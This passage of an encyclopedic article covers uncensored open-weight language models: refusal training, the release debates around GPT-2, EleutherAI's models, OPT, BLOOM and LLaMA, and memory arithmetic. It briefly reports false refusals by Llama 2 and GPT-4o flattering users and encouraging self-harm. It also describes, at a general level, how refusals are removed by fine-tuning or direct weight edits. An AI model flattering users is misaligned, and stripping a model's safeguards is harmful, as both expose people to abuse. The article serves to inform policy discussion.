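# Uncensored open-weight language models and the debate over their release

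## Open weights, base models and refusal training

An uncensored open-weight language model is one that anyone can download and run, and that does not refuse harmful requests. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. NPR's Huo Jingnan likened weights to the knobs and dials of a machine in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). Anyone with the weights file and some freely available software can run the model on their own hardware, even offline, and the developer cannot see what they ask.

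Most people know language models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on closed models. The developer keeps the weights, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Closed models are slightly stronger than open-weight ones. In October 2026 they held the top eight places on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with open-weight models a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

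People call different kinds of models "uncensored". EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, released GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia without training them to refuse anything, and Meta did the same with its first LLaMA. Hobbyists later built chat models designed to answer every question, and others removed refusals from models that had been trained to refuse. These cases differ in whether, and at what stage, training introduces refusals.

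### From raw text to a model that answers

Training begins with weights at random values. A training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. This stage, called pretraining, takes nearly all the computing. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) estimate in *LLaMA* that the largest LLaMA model needed about 21 days on 2,048 high-end chips to process 1.4 trillion tokens.

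Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed grammar, facts, programming languages and the habits of internet forums, but only continues text. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which OpenAI asked its base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. Instead of answering, GPT-3 continued with more prompts of the same sort, about the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

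The list is a fair guess at how the text would continue, since a line like that could easily come from a page of similar lines. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 treats the prompt as if it "was text on a random webpage" and tries to predict the pattern. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned model, answered the same prompt with a short account of people going to the Moon, taking pictures and sending them back to Earth.

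Base models are usable but awkward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 the purpose of a list in a piece of code, and it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They add that GPT-3 answers that question about half the time, and that it generally does better with a well-built prompt that includes examples.

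Instruction tuning removes most of the awkwardness. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. Contractors then ranked competing answers, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the tuned model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter base model.

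The final tuning run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Because tuning used so little computing, OpenAI described it as something that "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the results of pretraining without repeating it, and the tuning that shapes the model's behavior takes little enough computing for small groups to redo.

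### Teaching a model to refuse

Instruction tuning does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also follow bad instructions better. The remedy was to have models refuse some requests, but in January 2022 the company said that doing this reliably was an open research problem.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the model to answer safely. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with the safe answer the model should give. After a few thousand of these, the team switched to having annotators pick the safest of several answers, and used their choices to train a safety reward model, separate from the one for helpfulness. In one example from the paper, the prompt requests a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote the email,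 but the version trained with this feedback declined and recommended an honest use of email instead.

The team also tested how safety training affected helpfulness. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved greatly and average helpfulness stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often. These false refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at around 0.05%, but were far more common on a set of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. False refusals are one legitimate reason people look for a model that never refuses.

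Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse a request, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers allowed ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, on closed models as well as open ones.

### Three ways a model comes not to refuse

The simplest reason a model doesn't refuse requests is that nobody trained it to, which is the case with every base model. EleutherAI notes on the *GPT-NeoX-20B* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that the model will probably not respond the way ChatGPT does because it lacks RLHF tuning. EleutherAI repeats the point on the *Pythia-12B* page and adds that the model may generate harmful or offensive text. A base model can still occasionally produce a refusal if that is a likely continuation of the prompt, but it isn't following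 a policy.

A developer may also instruction-tune a base model on examples that contain no refusals. The resulting model chats like a commercial assistant but answers any request it can. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, gives WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example.

People can also remove refusals from a finished chat model, either by fine-tuning it further or by directly editing its weights to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* rates the direct edit as less resource-intensive because it needs no training run. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make this require a lot of resources.

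Published definitions of uncensored models do not match these routes, so counts from different sources may not be comparable. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, covers only models whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately modified. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* covers any model that lacks proper filtering and safeguards and can generate harmful content. GPT-J does not meet the first definition but arguably meets the second.

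| Model | Year | Parameters | Training after pretraining | Does it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | None | No; never trained to |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20 billion | None | No; never trained to |
| Pythia | 2023 | Up to 12 billion | None | No; never trained to |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 6.7 to 65.2 billion | None | No; never trained to |
| Llama 2 (base) | 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | None | No; never trained to |
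| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Instruction tuning and refusal training | Yes |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 2023 | 7 billion | None | No; never trained to |
| Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition | 2025 | 24 billion | Instruction tuning, with refusals removed | Rarely |

Meta published the two Llama 2 models in the table, base and chat, together, so anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could download the base model instead of removing them from the chat version. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to use the base model only after significant safety tuning, but no technical measure enforced this. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the model in the last row from the creator of the Dolphin family of uncensored models, who started from Mistral-Small-24B and combined fine-tuning with direct edits. According to Venice.ai's own figure, cited by 10a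 Labs, the model still refuses 2.2% of requests.

### Willingness, capability and toxicity

A model that never refuses may still be incapable of giving dangerous help. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it answered that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and will pull the ball in. The example shows that a model can comply with a request without answering competently, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-3 went wrong, because they chose the prompt to illustrate a failure.

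Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Bengio and colleagues describe refusal training as a way to resist misuse even when the model has potentially dangerous knowledge. A refusal therefore gives little indication of what knowledge the weights contain. Removing refusals gives access to expertise from pretraining without adding any, so it matters little for a weak model and a good deal more for a strong one.

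Toxic text is a third issue, which people often confuse with the other two. Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2 on ToxiGen, a benchmark for hateful language about particular groups of people. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model gave toxic output 24.60% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. The drop came from tuning alone, because Meta had chosen not to remove toxic documents from the pretraining data. About 0.2% of those pretraining documents scored as probably toxic.

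Training InstructGPT to follow instructions did not reliably make it less toxic. When Ouyang and colleagues gave no instruction about tone, it was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3 when they asked for respectful text, and much more toxic when they asked for toxic text. Such a model might seem civil to a user who never asks for abuse, but when asked, it produces more than the base model would.

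*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) found Mistral-7B-v0.1 more toxic than the Llama 2 chat models. The test used ill-intentioned prompts, so its scores reflect both a model's general tendency to produce toxic text and how readily it complies with such prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the lowest overall toxicity in the comparison, at 17.9, but scored near zero on ToxiGen. A toxicity figure can therefore mislead when quoted without the test it came from.

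### Open weights, open source and access through an interface

An open-weight model has downloadable weights. An open-source model must also come with its training code, its training data or a full account of that data, and a licence that lets people study, change and share the model and all these materials. The European OSAI Index checks whether models, including Pythia, have a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, a datasheet for the training data, a packaged software release, and licences that cover the data and training code. Many models with public weights would fail several of these checks.

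Meta's two releases show that open weights and detailed data disclosure do not always go together. In the LLaMA paper, Meta itemised its training data down to the percentage taken from Wikipedia, but it offered the weights only to researchers. With Llama 2, it opened the weights to commercial users but described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Which of the two was more open depends on what one wants to do. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), EleutherAI went further than either, announcing the release of weights, training code and evaluation code for a model trained on a named dataset, the Pile.

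Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the Wisconsin Law Review, call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification carried over from ordinary software, and argue that openness should be considered separately for each component of a model. James Landay writes in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that research and society need fully open-source models. Both points are sound, but the weights matter most for misuse, because anyone who has them can run and alter a model without seeing its training data.

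A developer that offers a model through an interface keeps controls that it loses when someone downloads the weights. It can filter requests and answers, as *Media Monitor* reports Anthropic does for hacking and biological weapons. It can also monitor use, check who its customers are, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and their owners could still share them.

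Developers can release filters alongside open weights, and Casper and colleagues think such tools can be very valuable to people who want them, but anyone running the model can switch them off. That leaves refusal training, which is built into the weights, as the remaining safeguard, whereas a closed service also has several safeguards outside the model.

### How much memory a model needs

A published model is of use only to someone whose computer can hold it. To run at a reasonable speed, the weights have to fit in memory, preferably that of a graphics card (GPU). The arithmetic is short:

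memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB, and GPT-NeoX-20B needs 40 GB, which is more memory than an ordinary gaming card has. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version needs 26 GB, which is consistent with Meta's statement that it runs on a single V100, a data-centre GPU sold with up to 32 GB.

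Quantization reduces these figures by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, but each weight can then take only 16 distinct values instead of 65,536, so the weights are heavily rounded and the model loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 7 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 billion bytes, or 3.5 GB, which fits on a mid-range laptop. The 24-billion-parameter Dolphin model drops from 48 GB to 12 GB, and the largest LLaMA from about 130 GB to 33 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because quantized formats also store scaling factors, and a running model needs extra memory for the conversation.

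Quantizing a model is a separate job from removing its refusals, and different people usually do each. For that reason, 10a Labs classes repackaged copies separately from originals. It finds that repackaging makes uncensored models practical for consumer hardware. The makers of these models seem to choose sizes that suit this hardware, as 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a model in that range takes up roughly 1.5 to 4 GB.

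## GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B: the first case for release

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 when it introduced the model in 2020. That summer, volunteers formed EleutherAI to build a public equivalent. By early 2022, EleutherAI had published four models with no refusal training, along with its reasons for thinking that publication would do more good than harm.

### GPT-2 and the practice of withholding

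OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

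OpenAI then released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, a practice known as staged release. The February version had 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

Between releases, outside researchers tested what the models could do. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell experiment judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples by hand, to imitate how a propagandist would work, so the 72% figure overstates the credibility of unselected output. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

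By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The lack of visible misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the full model had not been public during those nine months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

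Other groups soon replicated GPT-2 despite the delay, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling published their own copy, and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many others could do the same. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text, and that releasing one would therefore help defenders.

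Connor Leahy, a student who later co-founded EleutherAI, also trained a copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would release it, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. He conceded in an *Addendum* to his account that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. It scored 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 8.63 for OpenAI's model (lower is better). He still held it back, partly because releasing it would undermine his message that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns.

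Opinion at the time was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision against people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. The essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai, presented the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but did not say that OpenAI should have published the model.

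GPT-2 now looks harmless. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) notes that training a model of its class from scratch by then cost about $20. He links to an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019. Clark compares forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still badly wrong about when.

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It published a paper in 2020 and let developers send requests to the model through an API, but never published the weights. Researchers could read how the model worked and, with an account, see its answers, but they could not examine its internals.

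### A chat server sets out to copy GPT-3

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server, after someone jokingly suggested training a model like GPT-3 and someone else took the suggestion seriously. The group first called itself LibreAI and then took a name from the Greek word for liberty, according to a light-hearted history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021). Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and that anyone could join or read along.

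Building a model like GPT-3 takes text, engineering and computing power, and Leahy has called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Google lent EleutherAI its TPU chips through a programme for researchers. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave also offered GPUs, with no payment on either side. In return, EleutherAI would publicly thank CoreWeave, produce a compressed version of the resulting model and publish the weights.

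OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own dataset, the Pile, and released it with a paper around New Year 2021. It holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, grouped into academic writing, websites, prose, dialogue and miscellaneous material such as computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The mix leans towards scientific and technical documents and includes question-and-answer pages from the Stack Exchange forums. Anyone could download the Pile, so outsiders could inspect the training data of models built on it, which they could not do with GPT-3.

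EleutherAI released GPT-Neo first. The group considered its two versions practice runs and left them on hard drives for months before publishing them. The response surprised EleutherAI, and people soon downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

GPT-J-6B followed in June 2021. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki developed it with new training software while the larger project waited for hardware. It performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and Komatsuzaki said it could in principle run on any hardware with a bit more than 12 GB of memory, as InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reported. At two bytes each, 6 billion parameters take up 12 GB.

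| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | MIT | Google TPUs |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Apache 2.0 | Google TPUs, for about five weeks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Early 2022 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, for about 76 days |

Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including for profit, and neither forbids any particular use, even a harmful one. EleutherAI had also not trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

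Phang and colleagues write that each model was the largest public English-language model of its kind when it appeared, excluding an 11-billion-parameter release that performed poorly. GPT-NeoX-20B still fell far short of the original goal. EleutherAI had written code that could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but a worldwide GPU shortage kept it from doing so, and its largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

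Even so, GPT-NeoX-20B compared well with a public 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq project. Its developers, Black, Biderman and colleagues, found that it did better on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. They also published a checkpoint from every 1,000 training steps so that researchers could study how the model changed as it learned.

### The computing behind GPT-NeoX-20B

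Black and colleagues used twelve servers with eight A100 GPUs each. Training took 150,000 steps, and at each step the model processed about 3.15 million tokens:

150,000 × 3.15 million ≈ 472.5 billion tokens

A common rule of thumb turns this into an estimate of the arithmetic involved:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two halves of each step. To make its predictions, the model does about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, which makes four more. For GPT-NeoX-20B the result is:

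6 × 20 billion × 472.5 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

The estimate can be checked against the hardware figures. Black and colleagues report 1,830 hours of training at 117 trillion operations per second on each GPU. Across 96 GPUs, that comes to about 7.4 × 10²² operations, 30% more than the estimate. The likely reason is a memory-saving option in their configuration that makes the GPUs repeat the prediction part of each step instead of storing its results. This raises the factor used in the estimate from 6 to about 8, which gives 7.6 × 10²², close to the hardware figure.

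Training GPT-NeoX-20B would have taken a single A100 about 20 years. That is a little under a fifth of the computing OpenAI reported for GPT-3. Running the finished model takes far less computing power, and Black and colleagues recommend two high-end gaming cards or one workstation card. This difference between what it takes to train a model and what it takes to run one matters a good deal to the argument over release.

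### "Safety research needs weights"

EleutherAI published its reasons for release in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which InfoQ attributes to Leahy. The post describes release as a trade-off between risk and benefit, and concludes that publishing a model like GPT-3 would be "net good for society" because it would make more safety research possible.

EleutherAI argued that some of that research needs the weights themselves. The main example was interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Someone with only API access can do little of it. Some abilities also seemed to appear only in larger models, so studying small ones would not be enough. The group took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of the same design, in which case it was better to start studying that design while it was still fairly harmless.

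Leahy later explained in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast interview, that building a large model is extremely expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. Once EleutherAI had paid to build a model, academics and safety researchers with little money could do work they could not otherwise afford.

This part of the case has held up well. In 2022 Black and colleagues cited seven pieces of work that earlier public models had made possible, and researchers have since used GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the later Pythia models widely. It is less clear how much of this research depended on EleutherAI. FairSeq's 13-billion-parameter model was public before GPT-NeoX-20B, and in 2022 Meta released OPT and the BigScience project released BLOOM, both about the size of GPT-3. By early 2023 EleutherAI saw much more interest in releasing large models and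 felt free to concentrate on studying them. Its releases probably gave outside researchers a head start of around a year, which is useful in a fast-moving field but a smaller benefit than all the research done on the models.

### "Most of the damage was done when the paper appeared"

EleutherAI's boldest claim was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that building such a model was simple in theory and mostly a matter of scale. EleutherAI's post repeats an old remark about the atomic bomb, that the only secret was that it was possible. Anyone with enough money could now build a similar model, and OpenAI estimated its own lead at about six months at best. The post names six large models that other organisations had already built, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao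 2.0.

EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that those actors could get the technology anyway. Leahy said in the podcast that if a few hackers could build these models, the Russian government certainly could.

Neither 99% figure is a measurement, but the claim about well-funded organisations has proved right, as OPT and BLOOM show. A government that wanted a model like GPT-J in 2021 did not need EleutherAI's help.

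The post goes further, though, and says that if volunteers working in their free time can build such a model, "just about anyone can". EleutherAI's own history counts against this. Its volunteers had free use of hardware that few people could afford, and still could not reach GPT-3's size. Leahy's earlier attempt to copy GPT-2 used at least as much hardware as OpenAI had, and its code was close to the published description, but differences in the training setup made the copy much worse. In 2022 he thought that perhaps a few hundred people had hands-on experience of building large models.

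Published weights make the most difference to small groups and individuals, who can use them to adapt a large model without training one from scratch. Some of them misused GPT-J. In 2022 a YouTuber fine-tuned it on posts from the forum 4chan to make GPT-4chan, and in 2023 criminals advertised a chatbot called WormGPT that was reportedly built on it.

This is in some tension with the argument about research, because if weights help academics who could never train a model, they also help wrongdoers who could never train one. EleutherAI can answer that dangerous actors tend to be rich and safety researchers tend to be poor, so publication helps researchers more. That answer depends on how much harm a person with little money can do with the model. For GPT-J it was probably not very much, but each stronger model needs a new assessment.

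### "Secrecy is not security"

The post also argues that holding models back does not protect public debate from machine-written falsehoods. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with doctored photographs by banning Photoshop or the study of image manipulation. It considered cheap troll farms and social media algorithms more serious threats. It saw much of the concern over language models as security theatre, since a company loses little by putting its model behind a paid API and then claiming to have made the world safer.

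People had already compared language models to Photoshop in the debate over GPT-2. The Gradient replied that a tool that makes fakes much cheaper to produce can change how many of them people see, and that point still applies. But the flood of GPT-2 propaganda that some feared had not appeared by the end of 2019.

EleutherAI was drawing on a principle from computer security, "security through obscurity is not security". Engineers use it to warn against systems that are safe only as long as nobody learns how they work. The principle applies well to GPT-3's method, which was no longer secret once the paper was out, but less well to the model's weights. A company that runs a model through an API can watch for abuse and close accounts even when everyone knows how the model works. It is reasonable to doubt how well OpenAI used those powers in 2021, but they did give it some control over misuse.

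EleutherAI's research has since moved towards protecting open-weight models after release. It now develops safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning and helps run a programme on making models safer during pretraining. In its 2021 post, EleutherAI proposed studying attacks and developing countermeasures in general, but did not mention building protection into the weights. It now accepts that developers can do something about misuse of the models they publish, and it remains committed to publishing them.

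### Who does large-scale harm?

In the *GPT-NeoX-20B* paper, Black and colleagues also note that people who oppose releasing language models rarely propose to give up using them, and only want other people not to have them. They find this position hard to take seriously. They write that companies and governments with the money to train large models are "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

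Black and colleagues offer no data for the comparison, though it is plausible as worded, because a government has the staff, money and reach to run a propaganda campaign and a random individual does not. But a public release reaches everyone, including the small number of people who most want to cause harm, so the relevant figure is the total harm that all of them might do, rather than the harm one random individual might do. Black and colleagues do have a point that keeping the weights private does not restrain the company that holds them, which is a problem a release policy can't address.

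The balance between the risks and benefits of release shifts as models improve. GPT-NeoX-20B gave individuals a decent text generator. By 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes, AI had become so good at hacking that some people wanted to ban open weights altogether. Open weights also have a benefit, according to the essay, because they are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user. The essay's concern about dependence on a few companies is close to EleutherAI's, and it has grown as models have improved.

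Black and colleagues were more careful about whether their release would speed up AI development in general. They thought it would contribute little, because the organisations pushing hardest already had stronger models. This seems right about the weights but less so about the data. The developers of Jurassic-1, a large model from the company AI21 Labs, told the EleutherAI team privately that they had trained it on the Pile. AI21 sold access to the model without publishing its weights, so some of the volunteers' work went into the kind of closed product they had set out to offer an alternative to.

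### EleutherAI's limit and Leahy's later views

EleutherAI said in its 2021 post that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues also wrote that their case "hinges crucially" on the circumstances of this particular release, and asked other developers to think carefully about what they published, how and when.

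A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the limit never came close to affecting a real decision. Size is also a poor guide to how useful a model is, as raters showed when they preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3. The principle behind the limit, that a developer should not publish a model whose abilities nobody understands, is more useful than the number. Applying it would mean testing each model before release, but the post did not say what tests a model should pass.

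Working on an open server also made restraint harder for EleutherAI. Under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public", Phang and colleagues say that the group gave serious thought to its major releases but could not examine every conversation on the server in the same way, so it relied on its members' judgement for those.

In the 2022 podcast, Leahy said that publishing everything had never been EleutherAI's position, and that he strongly disagreed with associated groups that believed in it. He thought that releasing these particular language models did more good than harm. He was less sure about EleutherAI's downstream effects, some of which he said "may not have been a good idea". He compared the models to electricity, which people had once feared and were now glad to have, but added that someone who likes electricity need not approve of nuclear weapons. He expected that someone would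 eventually build a truly dangerous AI system, and hoped that its makers would be able to keep it to themselves.

By then Leahy was already running Conjecture, an AI safety company he had founded with Sid Black. By default, Conjecture did not publish its models. In early 2023, EleutherAI announced that the two had given up their leadership roles there. It became a non-profit research institute at the same time, with Leahy on its board. According to the Wikipedia biography *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence.

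Connor Leahy's work has changed a great deal, but his stated principle on releasing models has changed much less. He held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, set a limit on release in 2021 and repeated it in 2022. He also expected from early on that AI would become dangerous, and gave this as a reason to publish weak models while there was still time to learn from them. The same belief gives him a reason to oppose publishing strong ones. It does not settle where weak models end and strong ones begin, and developers with far more computing power than EleutherAI soon had to decide that for themselves.

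## LLaMA: limited access, the leak and Meta's response

EleutherAI let anyone download its models and use them for any purpose, but other developers released theirs with restrictions. In May 2022 Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers who applied. Two months later BigScience, a large research collaboration, let everyone download BLOOM but attached a list of forbidden uses. Meta again required researchers to apply for LLaMA in February 2023, and a week later someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

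### OPT-175B: weights on request

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3. It openly released the smaller models in the family, up to 66 billion parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access to OPT-175B.

The team wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before broader commercial use. It also wanted to save other groups the energy needed to train a similar model. Zhang and colleagues had found that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, sometimes after fairly innocuous prompts. They knew of ways to reduce this but did not use them because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. The application process restricted only the largest model, and the 66-billion-parameter model was trained on the same data.

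By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Staff checked every request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Successful applicants then received a download link.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allows only non-commercial research and rules out military, surveillance and biometric uses. The licence ends automatically if the user breaks its terms, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice. These terms gave Meta grounds for legal action, but Meta could not see what recipients were doing with the model, and ending a licence would not delete their copies. In practice, Meta controlled only who received the link.

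### BLOOM: weights for everyone, with forbidden uses

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and generates text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience trained it on a public supercomputer in France. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team wanted to balance unrestricted access with responsible use. It published the source code under the Apache 2.0 licence and wrote a separate licence for the weights.

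*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reproduces that licence in full. It forbids 13 uses, including breaking the law, harassing or impersonating people, giving medical advice, and predicting from someone's writing that they will commit a crime. Users also may not publish BLOOM's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The restrictions also cover fine-tuned versions and other models trained to imitate BLOOM's output.

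BigScience did not vet users beforehand, so it could act against misuse only after they had the model. In one clause it reserves the right to restrict misuse of BLOOM "remotely or otherwise", and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigScience has no connection to a copy running offline on someone's own computer, so it mostly can't exercise this right. To act against a harasser, it would first have to discover the harassment, link it to BLOOM and identify the person responsible.

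This type of licence became fairly common anyway. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had restrictions on behaviour, while 61.5% had open-source licences without such restrictions. The paper describes tools for checking whether users comply as "severely lacking". Software can often detect a licensed component in a product, but it is much worse at detecting how people use it. Such licences probably have more influence on companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations, than on anonymous individuals.

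### A smaller and better model

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it said it would grant access case by case to the same kinds of researchers as before, under a non-commercial licence, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". This time the process covered every size of the model.

LLaMA was much more attractive to people outside research than OPT-175B because it performed well for its size. To get the best model from a fixed training budget, earlier work had recommended about 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues also considered the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a small one. They trained the smallest LLaMA on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter, after finding that a model of this size kept improving even beyond that point.

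| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score | Toxicity, plain prompts | Toxicity, prompts asking for respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1% | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9% | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 57.8% | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 63.4% | 0.128 | 0.141 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects in the humanities, sciences and other fields. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-NeoX-20B 33.6%, so the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat a model 13 times its size. The smallest LLaMA slightly outscored GPT-NeoX-20B with a third of the parameters. It also took less computing to train. The rule of thumb used for GPT-NeoX-20B gives:

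6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.0 × 10²² operations

The figure for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was 5.7 × 10²². The same calculation gives about 5.5 × 10²³ for the largest LLaMA, nearly ten times as much.

Touvron and colleagues also briefly instruction-tuned the largest version, which raised its MMLU score to 68.9%. This single experiment was a minor part of their work, but it was an early sign of how easily others could turn LLaMA into an assistant.

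### Toxicity and model size

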